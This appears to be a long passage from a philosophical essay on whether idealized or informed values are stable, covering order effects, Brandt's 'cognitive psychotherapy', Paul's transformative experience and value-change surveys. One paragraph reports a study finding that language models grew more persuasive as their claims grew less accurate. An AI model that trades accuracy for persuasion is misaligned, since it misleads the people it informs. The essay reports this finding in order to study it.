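Among people who saw Switch first, 24 percent rated flipping the switch and pushing the hiker as morally equivalent, compared with 45 percent of those who saw Push first. People who had just condemned the push judged the switch more harshly, but people who had just accepted the switch didn't become much more willing to push. Showing that two cases are alike can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on which judgment the person has already made.

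The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated their two trolley cases as equivalent when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 percent, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Order effects were no smaller among the 40 percent of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

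Fifteen seconds is a poor substitute for years of reflection, and a rating of an imaginary emergency is weak evidence of a person's deepest values. General principles may be steadier than verdicts on cases, though order can affect them too. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. After seeing the cases in one order, 62 percent of philosophers supported the doctrine, compared with 46 percent after the other order. In the 2015 study the figures were 59 and 62 percent, which is no real difference, but support for another principle did shift. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 percent said that it is morally better to do harm face to face than at a distance, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push.

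The philosophers who reported stable opinions were presumably sincere, so a person's feeling that her opinion is settled is not good evidence that it is. A better check would be to present the same cases in both orders and compare the results. A person can't do this properly, because she can't forget the first case before she sees the second. But simulated copies of her could each see the cases in a different order.

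## Stability under new information

A simulated copy of the woman could also learn things that she doesn't know herself. Many philosophers have considered this the most important benefit idealization could offer her. Satisfying a desire probably does her little good if learning the facts would make her lose it, and they see no remaining reason to call a desire mistaken if it would survive every relevant fact. A *full-information account* defines a person's good as what she would want if she knew everything relevant about her possible lives.

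In an early version of this idea, which Sobel quotes, Sidgwick defines the desirable as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional forecast is hard to get. A man may know the hours, pay and staff turnover in night nursing and still feel nothing in particular when he imagines doing the job. He can learn those facts by reading, but he may need a night on the ward to learn how the work would feel.

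### From the informed self to the ideal advisor

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces how full-information theories of well-being developed. The simplest desire theory holds that something is good for me if I desire it, which fails for anyone who wants a strong drug and doesn't know its long-term effects. The obvious fix is to ask what I would want if I knew about the drug. But I might also need to know about the alternatives and be clever enough to understand what I was told. To choose between two films, I would need to know how each would affect me, and only someone who had seen both would know that. Finally, I would have to be rational enough to adjust my desires to this information.

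After these repairs, the informed self may have little in common with the actual one. Shemmer's example is an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The informed self would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but that has little to do with what would make the laborer's life go well.

Railton's theory avoids this because its informed self is an *ideal advisor*, who chooses for the laborer rather than for himself. He needn't recommend theorems, just as someone with an educated palate needn't recommend expensive wine to a friend who wouldn't taste the difference.

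Shemmer points out that knowledge alone doesn't make someone a good advisor. If the informed self wants leisure for himself and hard labor for the laborer, his preference reflects badly on him but doesn't show what is good for the laborer. Requiring him to be benevolent would help, but it would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is trying to define.

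Even a kind advisor can recommend something the actual person has no reason to do. Suppose the informed self converts to a religion, and the evidence permits this but doesn't require it. He sincerely wants his actual self to convert too, though that would be unreasonable from the actual self's point of view. Shemmer therefore suggests limiting the advisor to advice whose justification could make sense to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. He thinks even the best version of Railton's theory, which includes this limit, doesn't match what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

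The convert is also a problem for the information test, because if two people can have all the same facts and only one of them converts, "her values after full information" may not refer to any one set of values.

### One desire under Brandt's treatment

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) has the most detailed account of how information should act on a desire. Brandt takes desires one at a time and asks which would persist when the person confronts the relevant facts. He calls his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", although it is narrower than any real therapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt wants only facts and logic to change the desire, so he rules out all other influences, such as a therapist's prestige, evaluative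 language, rewards and punishments, or deliberately induced relaxation.

In an invented example, Ruth is fifty-eight and can hardly bear to spend money. Brandt is interested in what people want for its own sake, so the first step is to find out whether Ruth wants savings in this way. She sets aside every thought of what the money might buy and notices that she still wants a high balance.

The second step is to collect the information. She has a pension and owns her house, and another $10,000 wouldn't change how she lives. She has felt this way since she was nine, when her family was evicted.

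Then she rehearses it, because reading a summary once wouldn't be enough. Each time the desire is active, for instance when she is about to turn down a trip with an old friend, she pictures her actual monthly budget at seventy-five. Nobody tells her that she is being silly, since that would be evaluative language. By Brandt's definition, her desire to see a high balance is irrational if it fades and rational otherwise.

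A simple formula, which isn't Brandt's, shows why the repetition matters. Let s₀ be the desire's strength at the start, f the part that no amount of rehearsal would remove, and r the share of the removable part that is left after each rehearsal. After n rehearsals the strength is

sₙ = f + (s₀ − f)rⁿ.

With s₀ = 10, f = 2 and r = 0.9, the desire's strength is 9.2 after one rehearsal, about 4.8 after ten and about 2.1 after forty. A researcher who measured Ruth's desire after telling her the facts once would conclude that it was nearly stable, though most of it would disappear with repeated rehearsal. Brandt's verdict depends on f, which nobody can observe after a single rehearsal.

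Sennett objects that Brandt's definition makes a desire rational if no rehearsal of the facts weakens it. A compulsive eater may know exactly what he is doing to his body, and an alcoholic may still want to drink after losing his family, his job and his friends. Such desires would count as rational if rehearsing the facts didn't weaken them. Brandt anticipated this and accepted it for desires that people learned so early and so firmly that nothing can extinguish them. Sennett adds that a severely psychotic person, on whom the method has no effect, would have only rational desires.

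Sennett suggests a third category. Irrational desires would be those that the facts weaken, rational desires those that the facts create or strengthen, and non-rational desires those that the facts don't affect. This seems better than Brandt's two categories, especially because it separates values that information has shaped from values that it doesn't affect, even though both are fixed points.

Brandt could reply that his method is for people who function normally, and that saying how a desire *should* respond to the facts brings back the value judgments he wanted to avoid. But this doesn't resolve the case of the alcoholic.

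The method can also remove too many desires. Someone who vividly pictures chewing and digestion every time she sits down with friends may stop enjoying dinner parties, even though every fact she rehearses is true. To avoid counting her desire for company as irrational, Brandt would have to call those facts irrelevant, and for that he would need a standard of relevance other than their power to change what she wants. He tried to limit the problem by counting a desire as irrational only so far as repeated rehearsal would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that "would" still refers to a hypothetical case, so Brandt doesn't get the contrast he wants with what could merely conceivably happen.

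### Correcting means and changing ends

A man takes a herbal tablet for his blood pressure and stops when he learns that it doesn't work. He still wants lower blood pressure, so the information only corrected his belief about how to achieve that goal. A woman who has always eaten octopus reads that octopuses avoid places where they have been hurt. She begins to want them not to suffer, for their own sake, and this seems to be a new goal.

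David Hume thought that facts could justify only the first kind of change. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes present alongside Brandt's theory, he argues that reason can condemn a passion only if the passion rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. If neither is true, even a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reason.

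Hume's followers can explain the octopus case in two ways. Perhaps the woman already cared about suffering wherever it occurs, and she learned from the article that octopuses can suffer. Or perhaps she didn't, and the article caused a new concern in her, much as an advertisement might. On their view, a second reader could believe everything in the article and still order the octopus without making a mistake.

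According to Sennett, Brandt held that criticizing a desire can only mean showing what it would be if evidence and logic influenced it as much as possible. He never claimed that facts logically imply desires. A Humean will object that this predicts what someone would want without giving her a reason to want it. That seems correct, but the information test can still identify desires that depend on ignorance. It can't settle which matters more for a woman torn between her career and her sick father, because she may already know everything relevant.

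### The same fact told, pictured or dramatized

David Velleman and Don Loeb both doubt that "fully informed" describes a single state of mind, Velleman in a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good" and Loeb in a 1995 paper on full-information theories. A person can learn from a table of figures, a photograph or a film about one family that malaria kills young children. Each may change her desires by a different amount, and the fact itself doesn't determine which form is right. Brandt asked for ideal vividness, but a film can be vivid in many ways, depending on what the director shows.

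Experiments support the worry. NewsLab reports that Rebecca McEntee, Renita Coleman and Carolyn Yaschur gave people news stories about elder abuse, drug abuse and homelessness, with or without vivid writing and with or without photographs. The photographs advanced readers' moral reasoning, while the vivid writing made readers more compassionate but didn't advance their reasoning. Smith and Shaffer argue in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* that vivid details can help or hinder persuasion, depending on whether they fit the theme of the message.

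Sarah Fisher's work suggests a partial reply. People often choose differently between medical programs depending on whether they hear how many patients will be saved or how many will die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Fisher argues that many of these people may not be irrational, since they may not have noticed that the two descriptions are equivalent. If so, an idealization procedure could point out the equivalence and test whether their choices still differ. This should work better for rewording than for photographs, because a photograph of a sick child contains a good deal that a mortality rate leaves out.

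A stricter procedure would present each fact in several forms, such as a table, a photograph and a film, and test a desire separately against each one. The desire would pass only if the person still had it after every presentation. This removes the arbitrary choice of medium, but some people may have few values that pass, and the procedure doesn't specify what to do for them.

### Why inform anyone if there is no truth to find?

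Enoch's watch objection to idealizing applies to every full-information account. He grants that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones, but he doesn't think this is enough to justify idealizing, because many different theories could produce the same results. People ordinarily trust informed desires more, but that doesn't justify it either, since they may do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, in an independent order of value. He concedes that a philosopher who openly proposes to replace the ordinary idea of value with a tidier one may be entitled to idealize. Sobel notes that many defenders of idealization meant their theories that way, so this is a large concession.

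Sobel's reply, that idealizing corrects people's mistaken pictures of their options, depends on a view about what a desire is for. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel (2017) adds that a legitimate procedure can't rule out any object of desire in advance and can't be arbitrary. Privileging whatever people want on Tuesdays would meet the first condition but not the second, because it wouldn't reveal what they care about.

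Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that idealization had still not been adequately defended. Others prefer to do without it. Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* defends a theory based on actual desires and argues that ill-informed desires pose no real difficulty for it. Such a theory can say that someone who unknowingly drinks contaminated water satisfies one desire but frustrates many others.

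Sobel's reply works well for the marriage but less well for Ruth, because when she learns about the eviction, she learns where her desire came from but nothing about what a high bank balance is like. Her case also doesn't require her to know everything. Sobel himself points out that Bernard Williams asked only that people avoid false beliefs, and that David Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination.

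### Galaxy Joe

A human brain can't hold full information in the literal sense. In one thought experiment, the being needed to hold it is "galaxy Joe", who is descended from an ordinary man, Joe, and has an optimally efficient brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favorite world contains tiny mirror-like machines with light bouncing between them in complicated patterns. He can't explain to Joe why it is good, but he says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He also tells Joe that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

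Joe would agree with Galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but that doesn't tell him whether to trust the process. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Joe can't, or he may have become a stranger who started out as Joe. The problem looks worse when the process starts from other minds. Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog, for example, would want to consult a galaxy-sized mind that somebody had built up from the dog.

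Galaxy Joe may lack authority over Joe even if he needn't be the same person. According to Shemmer, Connie Rosati allows that an informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us seek it. The mirrors don't obviously relate to any concern of Joe's. Shemmer's limit on advice would probably exclude them too, unless someone Joe had reason to trust could follow the case for them. Both restrictions protect Joe from a stranger's tastes, but they would also have him ignore galaxy Joe even if galaxy Joe is right.

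Joe could also avoid this problem by learning only what bears on the choices he actually faces, and stopping while he can still understand his own reasons. His values would then be stable under that much information, but perhaps not under more.

### What happens when people learn the facts

Survey experiments test the effect of much less information. For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton and colleagues ran online experiments with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom saw customized information about income inequality and taxes. The information strongly affected people's views of inequality but barely changed their preferences on most taxes and transfers. However, support for the estate tax doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

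In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported seven survey experiments conducted over eleven years. Non-Hispanic Americans overestimated how many immigrants live in the country. Giving them the correct figures lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes toward immigration.

A policy preference is only a proxy for a value, so these results don't establish that these people's values are stable under information. Kuziemko and colleagues trace part of their result to low trust in government, so someone may have come to care more about inequality and still doubt that a new tax would reduce it. The estate tax result could mislead in the opposite direction, because a man who opposed the tax because he thought it hit ordinary families can change his mind without changing any of his values. Each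 of these experiments is also closer to one of Ruth's rehearsals than to all forty.

Longer exposure to information had more effect in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer's study of an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through the rainforest in Far North Queensland. Goodin and Niemeyer measured the jurors' opinions at the start, after an information phase with expert witnesses, and after formal discussion. Most of the change came in the information phase. Goodin and Niemeyer think the jurors were already deliberating in their own heads as they listened, so the result doesn't quite show that facts change opinions more than arguments do. The study also covered only one small jury.

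More recent work finds larger effects on opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The information test is about what a person would value if she knew the truth, so she doesn't fail it if her opinion shifts after she hears partly false claims. An AI that supplied the facts for someone's idealization would have to get them right, and a change in her values wouldn't show that it had.

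## What lived experience adds to information

Accurate information may leave out something that people learn only from experience. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the people to judge which of two pleasures is better are those who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, he counted it as the better pleasure. Mill expected these judges to prefer the pleasures of the mind to those of the body. He thought anyone who disagreed knew only one side, and he didn't suggest that a description of the other could replace experiencing it.

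If a good enough description could do everything that experience does, the experience test would check the same thing as the information test, but with more time and effort. The woman who reversed her ranking after having a child could have reached her new ranking beforehand by reading better studies.

### What Mary learns

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about light, color and the eye from black-and-white books and television. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would then learn what it is like to see red. *What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018) notes that most philosophers agree, including most who reject Jackson's conclusion that some facts are not physical.

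Philosophers disagree about what Mary learns. David Lewis argued that she gains the ability to imagine, recognize and remember seeing red, rather than learning a fact, and that in practice she can get this ability only by seeing red. Lewis had never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, and thought that no lesson could teach him what it tasted like. Hearing that it resembles Marmite wouldn't help unless he had tasted Marmite. Other philosophers think that Mary learns a new fact, or that she comes to know an old one in a new way.

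The two tests differ whichever of these views is right, because nobody could have told Mary, in words or figures, what red looks like. She might still want to stay in the room after reading every book in it, but no longer want to once she sees the tomato.

The dispute does matter for whether the childless woman's old ranking was a *mistake*. If Lewis is right, she wasn't missing any fact about loving a child of her own, so she wasn't wrong in the way Fred was. She would be more like a singing contest judge who can't hear pitch, whose ranking doesn't count for much even if he believes nothing false about the singers.

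### Paul's argument about having a child

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people considering parenthood are in Mary's position. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she describes someone who is able to have a child and tries to decide by imagining what it would be like. Guides for prospective parents recommend doing this, and Paul argues that it can't work:

1. To choose rationally in this way, a person must give each outcome at least an approximate value.
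2. The value she wants is the value of living through the outcome, so she needs to know roughly what that would be like.
3. She can't know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one.
4. She therefore has no basis for giving that outcome even an approximate value.
5. Having the child may also replace her core preferences, and she can't know beforehand which preferences she would end up with or what it would be like to have them.

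So she can't rationally choose to have a child, or choose not to, based on what she thinks it will be like. Guessing correctly wouldn't make her choice rational, because she would have had no grounds for the guess.

This is a different problem from ordinary uncertainty. In standard decision theory, the expected value of a choice *a* is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the probability of each outcome given the choice, and V is its value. Some rules for choosing under ignorance do without P. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can order the dish whose worst version would be least bad, and an adventurous one can order the dish whose best version would be best. Both know roughly what good and bad fish are like. But according to Paul, someone tasting Vegemite for the first time can't use either rule, because V is missing. It doesn't help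 to label the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting", since the labels don't say how strong the pleasure or disgust would be.

The fifth step adds that there may be two functions V, one for the woman now and one for the mother she would become. Even if other people's reports supplied all the values for both, the formula wouldn't determine which one to use.

*Choosing to be changed* explains that Paul's solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Someone who values discovery for its own sake can rationally choose parenthood for that reason, and someone who doesn't can rationally decline. But the answer can't settle what the woman values on reflection. A person with no desire for discovery may have good reason to stay childless even if one day of motherhood would reverse her ranking of motherhood and childlessness.

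### Learning something new and becoming someone new

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without that kind of experience. It is *personally transformative* if it changes her point of view, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A *transformative experience* does both.

Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches a person something but hardly ever changes who they are. Paul thinks becoming a parent does both for most people, though she accepts that some parents keep their core preferences.

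Experience can also change people's preferences while teaching them little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* recounts Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune from his aristocratic relatives. He fears he may then lose his ideals, and he asks his wife to regard that loss as the end of him. He grew up among the rich, so he presumably has a fair idea of what wealth is like, but he doesn't trust the person he may become once he has it.

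Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such decisions in 2006, before Paul. She held that beliefs and desires form the core of a person, so a "big" decision, which changes them irrevocably, produces a different person. If so, it's odd to say that the earlier person's values failed a test, because that person was replaced partway through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes Chan's milder view that the same human being survives but with a different *practical identity*, meaning the preferences, goals and ways of living that matter to self-interest. On that view, it makes sense to say that her values changed, but not that she must defer to the new ones.

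### Could she find out without having a child?

Many of Paul's critics reject the third step. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, says that she knew a good deal about parenthood before her own child was born. Her feelings for her sister, who is seven years younger, were sometimes like a parent's, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby and loved that baby herself. When her own child arrived, it felt much as she had imagined. Harman accepts that nobody knows *which* experience of parenthood she will have, but argues that people can know what some of them would be like. A woman can't be sure she will escape postpartum depression, but if she has been depressed before, she knows a lot about how it would feel.

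Paul thinks that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own, partly because it doesn't bring the same biological changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she replied to Harman that if Harman really did know what parenthood would be like, her earlier experiences had already transformed her. The third step then depends on a person's history, so it no longer holds for everyone without children. The claim also becomes hard to refute if anyone who anticipates parenthood correctly counts as already having had the relevant experience. But Harman's case doesn't show that information can replace experience, because she learned much of what she knew by loving a sister and a friend's baby. It mainly suggests that a smaller experience can sometimes stand in for a larger one.

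Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, grants that nobody can know beforehand what parenthood is like, but argues that people can often predict whether it will be good or bad for them. What an experience is like depends on its circumstances and on the person who has it. For example, "supertasters", whose taste buds are unusually sensitive, tend to dislike strong flavors, so a supertaster who knows that Vegemite is very salty can expect to dislike it without knowing what it tastes like. Parental depression is linked to emotional and behavioral problems in children, and parents of children with such problems report more stress, so a depressed woman has some reason to expect that parenthood would go badly for her at present. Sharadin thinks that even changes of character follow patterns. A selfish man who adopts a puppy may become less selfish,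 but he won't become completely selfless.

In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul accepts that experts can tell people how they are likely to react. She compares this to telling a man born blind that green would be his favorite color, which doesn't teach him what green looks like. But Sharadin hadn't claimed that it would. A bigger problem with using his answer to work out someone's values is that it shows only whether they would like or dislike an experience. The childless woman might learn that she would enjoy being a mother and still not know whether she would enjoy it more than the life she'd give up.

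Imagination might supply what prediction leaves out. In what Kind calls *imaginative scaffolding*, a person adds to, subtracts from and modifies experiences she has already had. Someone who knows other desert trails and has seen pictures of an oasis can know roughly what it is like to hike to one. Paul thinks this fails for fundamentally new kinds of experience, and Kind asks what counts as new. Climbers say that Everest changed their lives, but a climber who has used ice axes and oxygen masks on other high mountains has already had dangerous and exhausting climbs. Climbing Everest is a new kind of experience for her only if we divide experiences so finely that eating each strawberry is a new kind too. Kind concludes, partly from the example of skilled imaginers, that far fewer experiences are impossible to imagine in advance than Paul supposes. In *Learning to Imagine* (2022) she considers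 how people could train the skill.

Zimmerman and Ullman studied how people judge unfamiliar things. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a reasonable guess about a yellow one, and someone who has never seen a grape can guess from other fruit. But few people would call eating a yellow grape a new kind of experience. Comparison with familiar things would be much less useful to a man born blind who is deciding whether to have surgery that would let him see.

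In *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, Arpaly argues that human imagination is very limited and that people trust it even against good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives her example of a giraffe drinking coffee. Hardly anyone who pictures this notices that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. Similarly, relatives of a depressed person may disbelieve her because they are sure they can imagine how she feels. Arpaly thinks people could in principle work out what they miss in such cases. If she is right, much of what experience corrects is a failure to think of the details, and a procedure that supplied them could correct it too. But a person's confidence that she has already pictured motherhood would be very weak evidence that she has.

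Paul agrees that people can train their imaginations, and that novels and films help them sympathize with others. She still thinks there is an "epistemic wall" that only experience can cross. She suggests that anyone who doubts this try telling a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they have seen a graphic film about it.

Both sides can be right if knowledge of this kind comes in degrees, a point that *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* uses against Paul. Plausibly, nobody can *fully* know beforehand what parenthood is like, but Paul's argument needs the stronger claim that nobody can know it well enough to give it even a rough value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), argue that resemblances to familiar experiences often give people enough partial knowledge to do so. This seems the best reply to Paul's claim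 about rational choice. It gives weaker support to the view that idealization can leave experience out, because a rough value may be good enough for a decision and still give the wrong ranking when two options are close.

### Does it matter what it is like?

Harman also rejects the second step. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. All of them report a wonderful experience unlike anything they had expected, and their lives seem more fulfilling afterwards. Harman argues that someone could know from this that opening the box would be good for her, even with no idea what was in it.

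According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul answers that this person isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like, and that people should make such personal choices using values they themselves have assigned. That ideal is reasonable, but by answering this way Paul concedes that testimony can reveal the value of an experience.

*Choosing to be changed* questions whether the feel of an experience should carry much weight. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. If she values being a doctor and helping people in need, she has good reason to go, whatever the experience would be like. Similarly, someone who misses a football match to comfort a friend whose mother has died isn't choosing the better of two experiences. Krister Bykvist makes a related complaint, accusing Paul of "texture fetishism".

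Paul replies that she never meant to exclude other values, but that they often fail to settle a choice between two kinds of life. She adds that experience teaches people how to value things. Reading a picture book to a toddler is different when the toddler is one's own, and a mother may discover only then how much it matters to her compared with finishing a project at work.

The same could happen to Julia. After a month in Syria she might care more about emergency surgery, or about the elderly patients she left at home, and neither concern is about how she feels. So experience can change the weight of values that have nothing to do with enjoying the experience. It won't do so for every value, since someone can probably know that promises matter without having broken one.

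### Revealing and merely changing

An experience can change a person's values by revealing something about an option or about herself. Someone who tries pineapple and loves it has learned how it tastes to her. An experience can also change values without revealing anything. Paul gives the example of frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who has had one seems content afterwards, she says, that is no reason to have one. In another of her examples, vampires are delighted to be vampires, but that may only be because becoming a vampire makes people want to be one.

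Only the revealing kind of experience is clearly a test. Someone who tastes pineapple for the first time may or may not like it, so she learns something from trying it. If a lobotomy left patients content with any life at all, their contentment would be no better evidence about the life they went back to than contentment produced by brainwashing.

Many experiences do some of both. Harman compares two people who predict that they will be glad of a decision. A student thinks she will be glad tomorrow if she studies tonight, and this is a good reason to study, because she already wants to pass the exam. A fourteen-year-old thinks that if she has a baby now, she will be glad she did. She is probably right, but this is a bad reason to have the baby. She would be glad because she would love the child, which she would do even if having it so young had made her life much worse. Harman considers that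 later gladness perfectly reasonable, but not evidence that the choice was good. She thinks parents can still give useful testimony if they compare what they gained with what they lost, rather than asking themselves whether they are glad.

A small table makes the difficulty clearer. Let k be what the childless woman knows, including what things are like, and c be what she cares about. Having a child changes these to k′ and c′. The numbers are invented and show how strongly she prefers having a child to keeping her independence, so a negative number means she prefers independence.

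| | Old concerns (c) | New concerns (c′) |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge (k) | −2 | ? |
| New knowledge (k′) | ? | +3 |

To find out whether her old ranking depended on ignorance, we would need the bottom-left number, which is how she would rank the two lives with a mother's knowledge but her earlier concerns. If it is +2, learning what motherhood is like was enough to reverse her ranking. If it is −1, she would still have preferred independence with that knowledge, and her new attachment caused the reversal. She can't tell which is true by observing herself, because the knowledge and the attachment arrive together.

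The bottom-left box may not describe a possible person. Part of what a mother learns is what it is like to love her child, and it's hard to see how anyone could learn that without coming to love the child. Paul says something similar in reply to Bykvist, who wanted to treat the two kinds of transformation separately. She argues that in life-defining cases, what a person learns is so profound that learning it changes who they are.

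### Naivety and corruption

Michael DePaul raised a related problem in *Naivete and Corruption in Moral Inquiry* (1988) and in his book *Balance and Refinement* (1993). He argued that coherence among a person's beliefs is not enough, because her principles can agree perfectly with her judgments about cases while she still judges badly for lack of experience. More argument may not help, since she will assess it with the same naive moral sensibility. She may need more experience, and DePaul counts novels, films and music among the experiences that can help.

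Suppose a young man from a happy home believes that anyone who stays with a violent partner has freely chosen to. The belief fits his views on responsibility, and leaflets on domestic violence haven't changed his mind. Then he spends six months answering the phone at a shelter and comes to see the belief as obviously false.

But the kind of experience that corrects naivety can also corrupt. If the same young man had spent those months as a guard in a brutal prison, he might have come to think that a prisoner's pain hardly matters and adjusted his principles to fit. Either way, he would end in reflective equilibrium and see his earlier self as naive, so neither his coherence nor his hindsight would show whether experience had corrected or corrupted him.

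*Moral Transformation in Theory, Practice, and Application* (Good, 2024) describes how experience can help or harm a person's moral growth. Some experiences let a person see a virtue such as courage as attractive for the first time, and she must see it that way before she will work to acquire it. Others cause *moral injury*, which disrupts a person's character and prevents further growth. Good is especially concerned with moral injury in soldiers.

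Mill acknowledged that some people who know both higher and lower pleasures give up the higher for the lower. He argued that they had first lost the capacity to enjoy the higher, which fades easily without use. This lets him disqualify them as judges. But disqualifying a man who stopped reading poetry at forty requires deciding that he lost a capacity rather than outgrew a taste, and having experienced both pleasures doesn't settle that.

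DePaul's inquirer can't solve the problem by choosing her experiences carefully. She will probably stay naive if she avoids every experience that might corrupt her, but if she seeks such experiences out, she may have to assess them with corrupted judgment.

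## How much experiences change values in practice

The man at the shelter and the childless woman are invented examples, so they can't show how often experience changes people's values, or by how much. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this, mostly by giving people the same questionnaire before and after something happened to them.

### What the questionnaires measure

Much of this research uses ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. Some surveys ask people how important each value is. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire asks less directly, using short portraits of people. *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents* explains that respondents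 rate its 40 items from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". *Gender Prejudice Within the Family* quotes an item about a person who thinks it is very important to help those around them.

Schwartz arranged the values along two dimensions. One runs from power and achievement to concern for others. The other runs from *openness to change*, which includes self-direction and stimulation, to *conservation*, which covers security, conformity and tradition. A woman who values her free evenings and being able to move cities would probably score toward openness.

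People's scores on values tests change even when nothing dramatic happens to them. Psychologists usually measure this with the correlation between earlier and later scores, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if earlier scores don't help predict later ones. Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a guide from a company that offers values tests, gives an average correlation of 0.57 over two years in Italy and just under 0.6 over three years in New Zealand. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites an Australian study with two-year correlations ranging from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. With a correlation of 0.57, someone who scores one standard deviation above average, higher than about five people in six, will typically score a little over half a standard deviation above average two years later.

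Some of this movement is noise, because a person may answer 4 one day and 5 another without changing her mind about anything. Let r be the correlation over several years, and ρ the correlation over a couple of weeks, when her values have presumably stayed the same. A rough correction is

stability = r / ρ.

If ρ were 0.8, the Italian figure would rise from 0.57 to 0.71. People's values would then be considerably more stable than their raw scores indicate, though still far from fixed.

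Averages also drift over longer periods. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. On average, security and self-direction became more important to them, power and stimulation became less important, and achievement and conformity stayed about the same. Most of the change was among Millennials, the youngest of the four generations in the sample. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* also describes an analysis of German data from the 1990s, which found that family mattered most to people at around thirty. So a woman who has a baby at thirty and then cares more about family may have changed no more than her childless friends of the same age. To isolate the effect of having a baby, researchers also need to follow people of the same age who don't have one.

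### Parenthood

A 2018 study by Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo comes close to the childless woman's case. Sociotype reports that they followed Finnish couples from early pregnancy until three months after the birth, and also compared mothers with other women in a large European survey. Becoming a mother moved women toward conservation values. Those who had cared a lot about self-direction and stimulation put more weight on security and conformity afterwards. Part of this shift would be expected even without a baby, because people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time. The Finnish women were already pregnant when they first answered, so the study could not detect changes that happened while they were deciding to have a child.

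McHugh (2016), in *Value Change and Well-Being During Pregnancy and Postpartum, In First-Time Mothers*, questioned women during pregnancy and again after the birth. Some values became more important and others less, but the overall structure of the women's values stayed the same. The women also reported being less able to live by their values than before, and this was linked to their well-being. That can happen without a change in values, since a mother who no longer gets free evenings may still value them as much as she did before.

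*Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood* followed 248 parents and 294 people in relationships without children. It measured six kinds of goal, including achievement, variation and intimacy. The average importance of these goals hardly changed when people became parents. People who valued a goal more than others did largely continued to do so, and each person's ranking of their own goals was stable. The stability of individual rankings counts most directly against treating the childless woman as a typical case, because she reversed her own ranking. Women without children cared more about achievement and variation than mothers did, but according to the study, this reflects differences in who becomes a mother rather than an effect of motherhood.

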